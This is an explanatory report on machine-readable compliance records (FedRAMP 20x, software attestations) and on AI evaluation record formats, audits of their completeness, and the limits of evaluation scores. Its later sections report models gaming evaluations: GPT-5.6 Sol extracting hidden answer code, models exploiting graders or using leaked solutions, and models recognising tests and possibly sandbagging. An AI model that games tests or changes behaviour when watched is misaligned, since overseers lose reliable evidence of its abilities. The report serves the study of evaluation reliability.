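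Companies will bear most of the cost. FedRAMP declined to build software for them, saying this would take several years and require its budget to increase by three to five times or more. It expects commercial suppliers and non-profit groups, such as the OSCAL Foundation, to provide the tools and templates. More than 500 services hold Rev5 certifications, so even a modest cost per service would be substantial in total.

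### What the new record asks for

For each Rev5 control, the company must mark its status as "implemented", "partially implemented", "planned", "alternative implementation" or "not applicable". These five choices are close to the four on the 1989 form, but the company must now support its answer by describing what it does, how it confirms that the measure is appropriate and how it checks that the measure works. The record also includes an independent assessor's review and any replies from the company.

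A company that does not follow one of FedRAMP's own rules must explain why and describe the resulting risk to customers. An agency could learn much more from this explanation than from an unchecked box. The agency still has to read it, because software that sorts services by status can't easily judge whether a company's reason is a good one.

In July 2026 FedRAMP released a tool that checks whether a file matches its schema. Companies can use it to catch missing fields before they submit, but it doesn't check whether the information is accurate. Under the rules, the company is responsible for accuracy, even if an assessor or an outside tool supplied the information.

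### Key Security Indicators and the 20x pilots

The 20x process is built around Key Security Indicators, which describe outcomes such as restricting network traffic, logging changes and replacing passwords with other ways to sign in. Companies choose their own measures to demonstrate each outcome. FedRAMP (2026) recommends one automated method for each indicator in Class B and requires at least two in Class C, roughly the former "moderate" level, and at least four in Class D. A Class C company must also supply daily data for up to the past year, where available, so an agency can see whether a measure works all year or only around the time of an assessment.

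FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that companies made 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025, more than FedRAMP had expected. FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13. Every submission had to include machine-readable material, but none of the formal participants used OSCAL to structure it. Companies may therefore have objected more to OSCAL, or to converting old documents, than to structured data in general.

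A second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, tested the indicators at the "moderate" level and received 14 qualifying submissions. In its recap, FedRAMP (2026) credited the approach with "freeing security teams from the tyranny of checkbox compliance and performative security". Participants liked the speed and freedom, and no longer had to rush to finish paperwork before an audit.

This is FedRAMP's assessment of its own programme, and the participants were not typical cloud companies. The second pilot was open only to prioritised AI services, suppliers of tools FedRAMP considered a critical need, and companies that had passed the first pilot. The recap describes the participants' experience of the process and does not compare the security of their services with that of Rev5 services.

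In the pilot, consistent schemas made reviews faster, but so did short explanations of what each piece of evidence was for, clear definitions of what would count as a failure, and the assessor's comments next to the company's results. Reviews also went faster when assessors had examined the code behind the automated checks. Much of the time saved therefore came from recording the reasoning along with the data.

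The same freedom made the assessors' work harder. They valued the collaboration but were unsure how deeply to test and how much of a service to cover. With a fixed checklist, an assessor at least knows when the work is finished. If each company designs its own measures, one assessor may accept a summary that another would want to test, yet both services receive the same certificate. FedRAMP acknowledged that assessors needed more guidance.

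Requiring a minimum number of automated methods does not solve this, because a company could write two scripts that read the same setting in slightly different ways and count them as two methods. An assessor who reviewed the code would probably notice, but one who only counted the methods would not. The requirement could become another box to tick unless assessors agree on what makes a method good enough.

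### Telemetry and text written by AI

RFC-0024 also encouraged companies to replace written accounts in the records with "deterministic telemetry", meaning reproducible data collected directly from a system. For the office laptops, this would be the password setting read from each machine instead of a paragraph about the password policy. The proposal excluded generative AI output from this category because such output is not a factual record of the system's state. The March outcome still strongly recommended telemetry for Classes C and D, where feasible.

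FedRAMP accepts some uses of AI. Schellman reports that the 2026 rules are meant to be loaded into a language model or compliance software, partly because so many of them refer to one another. This is a sensible use of AI that could help a small company find out what it has to do.

But a language model can also draft a convincing explanation for every rule within minutes, without any access to the company's systems, and the file would pass the schema check. Paperwork used to require someone to think about each control, even though it never proved that security was good. AI removes that requirement, so telemetry and independent testing become more important, particularly for the parts of the record that remain in prose.

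### Whether agencies use the results

In autumn 2026, FedRAMP granted the AI company Perplexity the first full Class C certification under the new rules. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported seven full certifications in Class A, the new entry level, and nearly 100 products that had begun the process. Another 12 services had pilot certifications in Class B, and more than a dozen, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had them in Class C.

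FedRAMP said agencies were already using the pilot products widely but that it lacked the data to show it. In July its public marketplace had also stopped showing how often agencies reused an existing authorisation. Even good usage figures would show only that agencies were buying the services, not how often an agency noticed a problem in the data and got the company to fix it.

### Software suppliers and the reversal of January 2026

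Agencies also run a lot of software on their own computers, outside FedRAMP. In 2020 it emerged that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which among other measures promoted the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. When someone announces a flaw in a widely used component, a customer with good SBOMs can search them instead of asking every supplier.

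An SBOM is useful for this only if it is complete and uses names that the customer's software recognises. Otherwise the search may find nothing and make the program look safe, as with the empty product fields in the NVD.

In September 2022, OMB memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to collect attestations in which suppliers state that they follow secure development practices, but it let agencies decide whether to ask for SBOMs. Suppliers could generally assess themselves, so agencies received signed statements with little supporting evidence. In January 2025, President Biden ordered a stricter version, with machine-readable attestations and supporting evidence that CISA could check. President Trump cancelled that plan in June, before anyone could learn whether the evidence would make attestations more useful.

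In January 2026, OMB's memorandum M-26-05 withdrew the attestation requirement. OMB argued that the policy had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, and told agencies to set their own requirements according to risk. Agencies may still use the attestation form or ask for an SBOM.

FedRAMP published its proposal to require machine-readable packages in the same month. The two decisions can be reconciled because FedRAMP requires an independent assessment for Classes B to D, while most attestations depended on the supplier's word. Dropping a weak form may reduce security only slightly. But agencies can now ask the same supplier for different evidence about the same product, which recreates some of the duplicated work that common formats were meant to remove.

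## The formats for AI evaluation results and what public records contain

AI developers and researchers publish test results in papers, blog posts, leaderboards and software logs, each with its own layout. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected about 230,000 results for more than 22,000 models and counted 31 formats. They propose a voluntary common schema of the same name. A related project, Evaluation Cards, has used these records to check how much testers disclose. Most records contain a score and very little about how testers obtained it.

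### From a harness log to an Evaluation Card

The formats build on one another in four layers:

| Layer | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harness log | Prompts, answers, scores and settings from one run | The evaluation harness writes it automatically |
| Every Eval Ever record | The main facts about a run, in the same fields whatever the source | A contributor or a conversion program |
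| Benchmark description | What a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) should measure, its scoring method and its known limits | The benchmark's creators, or software that summarises their papers |
| Evaluation Card | The run record, the benchmark description and basic facts about the model | Software that joins the other sources |

Harness logs have the most detail. Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, records the task, model, software versions, settings and a trace of every question in one log. HELM, from Stanford University, spreads similar information across several files. The lm-eval-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, saves individual answers only if the user turns that option on. The three formats are incompatible, so Batzner and colleagues wrote a converter for each.

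An Every Eval Ever record has five blocks:

1. **Source:** who ran the test, how they are related to the model's developer, and whether the contributor took the result from a document or from a run.
2. **Model:** which version, and whether the tester used a company's online service or ran the model locally.
3. **Settings:** for example the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of an answer.
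4. **Results:** each score, with its scale and whether a higher number is better.
5. **Individual answers:** an optional second file with the prompt, answer and score for every question.

About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the schema's design. A field qualified only if somebody already reported it, most contributors considered it necessary for understanding or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to supply it. This keeps the schema practical, but a fact that no tester yet reports cannot get its own field, however useful it would be.

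*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the layer that joins everything together. Its website has a detailed view for researchers and a plainer one for officials, which reports missing settings with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A program called Auto-BenchmarkCards writes the site's benchmark descriptions by using a language model to summarise papers and web pages. Both projects belong to the EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by the University of Edinburgh, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes AI models and datasets.

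Other formats serve some of the same purposes. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sanchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similarly named disclosure card for individual evaluations. Eval Factsheets documents how an evaluation works but has no schema for the data from each run. Croissant describes datasets, and Batzner and colleagues modelled their design process on it. STREAM covers chemical and biological tests in developers' reports.

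### One record, field by field

Reuel and colleagues print a record for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which took a suite of five benchmarks called HELM Capabilities. These are the main fields for one of the five, MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | 0.2.2 | The edition of the schema |
| `evaluation_id` | The suite, the model and a time on 30 April 2026 | Identifies the run, but the time is when somebody created the record |
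| `source_type` | documentation | The contributor copied the score from a published source |
| `source_organization_name` | crfm | The Stanford centre that runs HELM |
| `evaluator_relationship` | third_party | The tester did not develop the model |
| `eval_library` | helm, version unknown | The harness |
| `model_info` | openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | The model and its dated version |
| `inference_platform` | unknown | The service that ran the model |
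| `metric_config` | "COT correct", 0 to 1, higher is better | The share of correct answers when the model reasons step by step |
| `score` | 0.713 | 71.3 per cent |

The field that records whether higher or lower scores are better prevents serious misreadings, because a score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language but poor on a programming test.

Nobody could rerun the test from this record because it lacks the harness version, the temperature and the maximum answer length. These details are missing because the contributor took the score from a leaderboard. They were probably never secret, since HELM logs the settings of each request and the converter can copy them. The schema also requires the record's creation date but makes the test date optional, so a recent record can contain an old result.

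The record contains a sixth result, a "Mean score" of 0.634, which is the average of the five benchmarks. The schema has no field to mark it as an average, so simple software would count it as another benchmark. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, a contributor complained of having to guess which entries were averages. Another dispute in the review, which had 79 open comments, was about `evaluator_relationship`. If a website republishes a developer's own score, the record might describe either the website or the developer as the evaluator. A proposed fix would count whoever ran the test as the evaluator.

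### Why LLaMA 65B has two scores

LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has two published scores on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. It scored 63.7 with the HELM harness and 48.8 with the lm-eval-harness. A harness controls how each question is phrased and how the model's reply is interpreted, so changing the harness can change the test. Someone who compared LLaMA's 48.8 with a rival's HELM score of 60 might wrongly choose the rival, even though LLaMA scored higher on HELM.

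In Every Eval Ever, each score has its own record, and `eval_library` identifies the harness, the software that ran the evaluation. If a record doesn't name the harness, the validator, a program that checks whether new records conform to the schema, gives a warning but still accepts it. An analyst can then leave that record out of a comparison.

Recording the harness name prevents an unfair comparison but does not settle which score better reflects what the model knows. Batzner and colleagues deliberately leave that question to readers. The name also doesn't explain the 14.9-point gap between the scores. To explain the gap, an investigator needs the prompts and individual answers from the optional file.

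Two scores with the same label can also measure different things. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some programs count N in words and others in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. For the same total error, Llama-2-7B's perplexity is 8.79 when N is counted in words and 5.47 when it is counted in tokens. A table that mixed the two would seem to show a large difference in quality.

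Contributors cannot edit a record once the project has accepted it. A correction is a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays in the database with a flag and a reason. Keeping old records avoids a problem with iPost, which overwrote its earlier results. If a developer claims that a leaderboard used an outdated harness, the maintainers mark the result as disputed and invite a new one. They had not yet had to do this when they described the procedure.

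### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues audited 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, in the collection as of 4 June 2026. They chose what to look for by reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewing 12 people who produce or use evaluations.

They then ran several automatic checks. To count as reproducible, a result had to include the temperature and the maximum answer length. Results from agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, also had to include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. For benchmark documentation, they counted how many of 28 fields were filled in, giving partial credit for fields with several parts.

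| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lacked at least one field needed to rerun the test | 96.5 per cent (48,698 of 50,461) |
| Combinations without a maximum answer length | 95.6 per cent |
| Combinations without a temperature | 93.9 per cent |
| Agentic combinations without a plan or limits | 100 per cent |
| Median completeness of benchmark documentation | 10.7 per cent |
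| Pairs of model and benchmark with only one reporting party | 98.2 per cent of 49,865 |
| Basic reproducibility fields that developers filled, where both they and third parties had reported | 0.0 per cent |
| Basic reproducibility fields that third parties filled for the same 180 pairs | 16.6 per cent |

These figures describe what reached the database, which may be less than the testers disclosed. For example, a paper can give the temperature in an appendix, but a contributor might copy only the table of scores. If contributors took developers' scores more often from announcements and third parties' scores more often from logs, that could also explain part of the gap between the two groups. But developers do leave out important details. The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* criticizes OpenAI for reporting many results without the number of trials or a description of how it ran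 the test.

The median of 10.7 per cent, or three fields out of 28, is low mostly because Auto-BenchmarkCards had described only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks that GPT-5 had been tested on, those with such a description had an average of 93 per cent of fields filled in, and the rest had 11 per cent. The creators of a benchmark without a description may have documented it well elsewhere. A language model wrote the descriptions, so the 93 per cent average is not evidence that the creators documented anything themselves.

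The finding about single reporters matters because second reports often disagree. In 181 cases, Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from different organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric. In 94 of them, or 52 per cent, the scores differed by more than 5 per cent of the scale. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which can easily produce a gap of five points on a test with 100 questions. The software that matches names was also right for only 77.4 per cent of a sample of benchmarks, so it may have compared different tests or missed second reports. In one flagged case, one organisation reported a score of 20.9 per cent for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8 per cent. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models.

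Batzner and colleagues measured gaps in a different way. They calculated how often each of the 31 formats filled a field, then averaged the formats equally:

| Field | Average fill rate |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100 per cent |
| Link to the benchmark's source | 96 per cent |
| Identifier for the metric | 77 per cent |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30 per cent |
| Service that ran the model | 27 per cent |
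| Temperature | 23 per cent |
| Maximum answer length | 23 per cent |
| Number of model parameters | 3 per cent |
| Model licence | 3 per cent |

The service that ran the model is missing or "unknown" in 98 per cent of individual results, compared with an average of 73 per cent across formats. A few large sources supply most of the results, with about 71 per cent coming through alphaXiv, a website for research papers.

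### Why the latest figure looks better

The Evaluation Cards website now gives a lower figure. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78 per cent of 134,652 combinations leave out at least one item needed to rerun the test. The coalition also changed the rule, so the lower figure is not evidence that testers became more open.

The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items, including the harness version, the test set and the number of attempts. The new rule is stricter because it covers more items, but any one of several fields is enough for most of them. It also sensibly doesn't require the answer length for tests that use the model's probabilities instead of a generated answer.

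Under one part of the rule, testers who describe an agentic set-up must report more than those who leave it out. They must disclose how many attempts the model had and how the software handled long conversations. If nothing in the record indicates whether a run was agentic, the rule skips both items, much as an XCCDF score leaves out unchecked rules.

### What happened when researchers reran published tests

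Even complete settings may not be enough to reproduce a score. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older open models, Pythia, Vicuna and Falcon. After converting HELM's published results and their own to the common schema, they were able to compare them question by question for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

The three failures all involved a benchmark that asks whether two product listings describe the same item. Both runs used the same instructions, random seed and question numbering, but they had no questions in common. A newer version of pandas, a data-handling program, had put the listings in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. The researchers noticed because Every Eval Ever identifies each question by a code calculated from its text and correct answer. If they had matched questions by number, they would have compared scores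 on unrelated questions.

Pythia's published answers on a reasoning benchmark were all blank and scored zero. The model had started each answer with a line break, which was also the signal to stop, so the software cut the whole answer. When researchers ran Pythia with different software, it gave real answers and got a low score, but above zero. They could see the blank answers in the common record, but had to go back to HELM's own files to find the cause.

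A third benchmark, on factual knowledge, produced the same score about 92 per cent of the time. Its settings make the model's answers partly random. If a model has probability p of getting a question right in one run, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.04, that is 92.3 per cent, so this level of agreement does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong. The published settings also specified five answers to each question, but the file contained only one.

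HELM's instructions gave the temperature and maximum answer length for the reasoning and factual benchmarks. Both benchmarks would therefore pass the audit's basic reproducibility check, even though the published score of zero for one of them was false. The individual answers were more useful than the settings for finding this error.

### What shared records have made possible

The common format has also helped researchers compare scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. GPT-5.4 solved 45.1 per cent of the tasks in the CocoaBench benchmark with either Codex or OpenClaw as its scaffold, but each task cost about $0.70 with Codex and about $1.00 with OpenClaw.

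On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks a model to reproduce published research, the better scaffold depended on the model:

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 per cent | 42.2 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 per cent | 77.8 per cent |

If a record names the model but not the scaffold, a reader could conclude from these results that Opus 4.5 is either much better or somewhat worse than its predecessor. The scaffold is part of elicitation, so an assessor trying to determine the most a model can do needs to know which scaffold the testers used.

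Researchers can also use individual answers to estimate how hard each question is. Batzner and colleagues used a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), so an AI model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. They fitted the formula to three benchmarks, including 69 models' answers to 198 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond. They concluded that models might soon solve most of GPQA, while a word-puzzle benchmark had harder and more varied questions and would probably stay useful for longer.

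Reusing results also saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating every test in the database would cost between about $4,000 and $368,000, and they consider the upper part of that range more realistic. They assume short questions and leave out agentic tests, which cost much more.

The people who built the format produced these demonstrations, and several of them also co-wrote a study that used the data to examine when benchmarks become too easy. Their work shows that shared records help researchers find errors and explain differences, but it does not yet show an outside body using a record to make a developer correct a problem.

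### Accepting incomplete records

Every Eval Ever requires few fields and accepts a record even when most optional fields are empty. The audit shows that the project would have had to reject nearly every record if it had required the settings needed to rerun a test. But a bare score from a blog post and a full log both conform to the schema, so users have to filter out weak records themselves.

The EvalEval Coalition tries to make gaps in evaluation records visible. In *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, it promises not to estimate missing scores and describes an absent field as "a claim not made". This improves on the empty product fields in the NVD, which software could mistake for the absence of a flaw.

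The tools do not apply the principle everywhere. When the lm-eval converter finds no numerical score for an individual question, it records a score of 0 and marks the answer wrong. A technical fault then looks the same as a failure by the model, a confusion that XCCDF's "error" result was meant to prevent. Contributors have also not agreed on when to write "unknown" in a field. Software that measures completeness has to count such fields as empty, or contributors could fill every gap without disclosing anything.

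### Who has adopted the formats

InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a Hugging Face feature, launched in February, that gathers scores from model pages into leaderboards. The files that define its benchmarks use a format based on Inspect, so a government institute's tool now helps shape how a large commercial platform defines its tests.

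Scores can also be copied from Every Eval Ever to Hugging Face. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that supports four benchmarks and flags any conflict with a score already on the model's page. Hugging Face requires only the dataset, the task and the score, but the converter adds a link to the full record. A model's author can hide results on the model's page, including an outsider's low score. The Every Eval Ever record remains, but a visitor to the page would have no reason to look for it.

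Hugging Face helps run the coalition, so its support is not an independent endorsement. The same applies to IBM, which IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* presents as part of the team. A proposal in Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, would base the AI test records on Every Eval Ever, which is a smaller but more independent sign of interest.

The only government involvement Reuel and colleagues mention is "ongoing engagement" with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. Developers' own reports account for 8 per cent of the combinations on the Evaluation Cards site, and that 8 per cent may include scores that others copied from developers' publications.

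### Percentages and "verified" badges

Evaluation Cards gives no letter grades, pass marks or completeness rankings. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents thorough documentation as proof of a good evaluation. They admit that they cannot fully prevent it.

Each model's page on the website nevertheless has a "DOCUMENTED" badge with a percentage that people can easily use as a grade, for example "36%, 14 / 39 reported". The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* states that the collection does not certify models or replace an audit, but it also advises officials to read the badge "at a glance" and treat a low number as a sign of claims that are hard to verify. The coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* gives companies a checklist to complete before a launch and tells them that completing it will raise their percentage.

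For some fields, this pressure is mostly helpful. A developer who publishes the temperature only to improve the badge still gives readers a fact they need. The checklist also asks for safety results and a way for outsiders to test important claims. The danger is greater for fields such as a benchmark's known limitations, where a vague paragraph counts as much as a frank one. Nobody has yet shown that developers are gaming the percentage, but few have had much reason to, since no regulator or large customer is known to rely on it.

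The word "verified" is more likely to mislead because it means different things on the two sites. Hugging Face gives its badge to results from tests run with Inspect on its own computing service. The badge is useful evidence that the run took place, but a developer could still run a test several times and publish the best score. On Evaluation Cards, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, the mark means that an organisation submitted the result through its own Hugging Face account, so a developer can get one for a score that nobody else has checked.

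## What an AI evaluation score does not say

Software can read a laptop's minimum password length directly and get the same answer every time, but an AI model has no setting that shows whether it can help someone break into a computer network. Evaluators can only give the model some tasks, under conditions they choose, and infer from its performance what it would do on other tasks for other people. Most public records omit details that an outsider would need to rerun the test, but even a complete record leaves the reader to make that inference.

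### No successes in 100 attempts

Suppose evaluators give a model 100 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)^100, which is 5 per cent when p is 2.95 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the evaluators can rule out success rates above about 3 per cent, but not lower rates.

The difference between success rates of 0 and 3 per cent matters because users can keep trying. At 3 per cent, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.97^100) of succeeding at least once. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row put the upper limit on the success rate at 3/n, so evaluators need about 3,000 consecutive failures to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. A reader needs the number of attempts as well as the score of "0%" to work out this limit.

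Attempts are often not independent, so a score can count one mistake several times. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents (models with tools) on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. One agent, GLM 5.3, solved 21 with web access and 26 without it, largely because, with web access, it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the others. Similarly, 100 attempts at one hacking exercise reveal much less about hacking in general than single attempts at 100 different exercises.

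Scores above zero also vary by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model completed 11 of 15 customer-service tasks in one run and 13 of 15 in a rerun with identical settings. The best result in TheoPhysEval, 49 of 50 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, came from a single run. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, a success rate from 89 to nearly 100 per cent would fit that result.

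The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends running several trials per question and giving a margin of error for each score. Many testers do neither. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

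### How hard the testers tried

The evaluators' 100 failures support the 3 per cent limit only under the conditions of the test. A user with a better prompt, better tools or more computing power may succeed much more often.

*More compute, more capability*, a paper by the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the effect of computing power on hacking tasks. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The strongest models had a horizon of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens. No model could complete a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

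The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI has said the longest task in this set is 12 hours, so the estimate seems to go beyond anything the models attempted. The gain also varies by subject. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because an agent can test whether its code runs but can't easily check its medical advice. An evaluator therefore can't correct a low-budget score by adding a standard amount. Scores at several budgets are more useful because they let a reader see whether performance was still rising when the test stopped.

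The scaffold also affects the score. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found smaller differences when it tested two models with three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Pass rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. With a tight token limit, the scaffolds that used the most tokens would probably have failed more tasks.

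How much the scaffold affects model rankings depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings agreed when the same models did the same tasks with different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Both estimates have wide margins of error. Even on CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 changed places when testers switched scaffolds, as the shared records in the previous section showed.

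For a safety decision, a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. A model that carries out an attack with a poor scaffold is capable of it, but to interpret a failure, the reader needs to know how hard the testers tried to make the attack work.

### Whether the tasks support the claim

Suppose the model in the earlier example solves 16 of 50 hacking exercises, and the assessor concludes that it can carry out simple intrusions. That conclusion depends on the exercises resembling real intrusions. Someone attacking a company has to choose a target, avoid detection and cope with systems that may have no known weakness, while each exercise has a known solution. The exercises might still predict real intrusions well, but the assessor has to argue for that separately.

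Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for construct validity.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2 per cent |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4 per cent |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2 per cent |
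| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10 per cent |

Almost half of the definitions covered ideas that researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". The choice of questions can also narrow what a score means. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on it may still struggle with larger numbers.

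These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper. The review covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so it is only indirect evidence about the safety tests in developers' reports.

TheoPhysEval shows how evaluators can keep a claim narrow. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents match world experts at well-defined calculations, but explain why this does not make them equally good at physics research. A physicist first has to choose a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation, and the benchmark tests only what comes after. The researchers say they have not measured these earlier skills, but in their experience agents are still poor at choosing questions and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. A reader who saw only "theoretical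 physics, 98 per cent" would miss the distinction between calculation and research.

Automation can make the mismatch worse. The International Network warns that grading by machine pushes evaluators towards abilities that machines can easily score. Automated security checklists are similarly biased towards settings that software can read.

### Errors in the answer key and the grader

SWE-bench Verified was once a standard measure of AI models' programming ability. Its 500 problems come from real open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and writes its own fix. Software then runs the project's tests, which the model has not seen, and the model passes only if its code passes them all.

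OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after experts had screened the problems, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for repairs to additional faults that the description left out.

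The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were giving its model trouble. But if a model could not fairly solve any of the 82, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent. Beyond that point, a higher score might reflect knowledge of the hidden tests more than programming skill.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the apparent failures. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and the model had been right in every such case. They found these errors because the model's answers differed from the key, so this check would not have revealed a mistake that a model and an expert both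 made.

A grader can also pass work that deserves to fail. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its programming tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, and the estimate depended heavily on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated:

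| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated task length | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others on the long-term trend and on additional benchmark scores from OpenAI. A record with "11.3 hours" in its score field would conform to almost any schema but would leave out METR's doubts and the evidence behind its conclusion.

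Full logs let evaluators check how a model earned its score, which they cannot do from the score alone. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, used a language model to search the logs of its own past agent tests and had people review the results. It found cases in which models had used leaked solutions or exploited the grader.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, unlike a password setting, which stays the same when somebody checks it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It asked 12 models to classify 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89,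 and the newest model from each of the three companies compared did better than its predecessors.

Some of this may reflect writing style. In one experiment, every model judged real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the least test-like. The study also measured whether models could spot tests when researchers asked them to. It did not measure whether they do so unprompted or act on it.

Evidence is mixed on how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened models' awareness of being tested and found that their safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change varied. Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open models and found at most small effects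 on the models' answers.

A model that recognises a test can behave better or worse than it otherwise would. It might behave well because it expects to be watched, or misbehave because it thinks a simulation has no victims. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Evaluators therefore can't apply a simple correction, even when they know the model recognised the test.

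Developers commonly count how often a model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported such remarks in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one test of Claude Opus 4.7. Li and colleagues treat such counts as a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. This uncertainty also makes it harder to judge whether training has improved a model's behaviour. OpenAI found that training against deception reduced covert actions but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

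### Selective reporting and training towards the test

A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that some developers had privately tested many versions of their models there and could publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

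The ranking's operators replied that any developer could submit models, and that a company that chose to submit fewer than its rivals was not being treated unfairly. They also objected that the paper's estimate of how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data came from a separate automated benchmark, not the live ranking.

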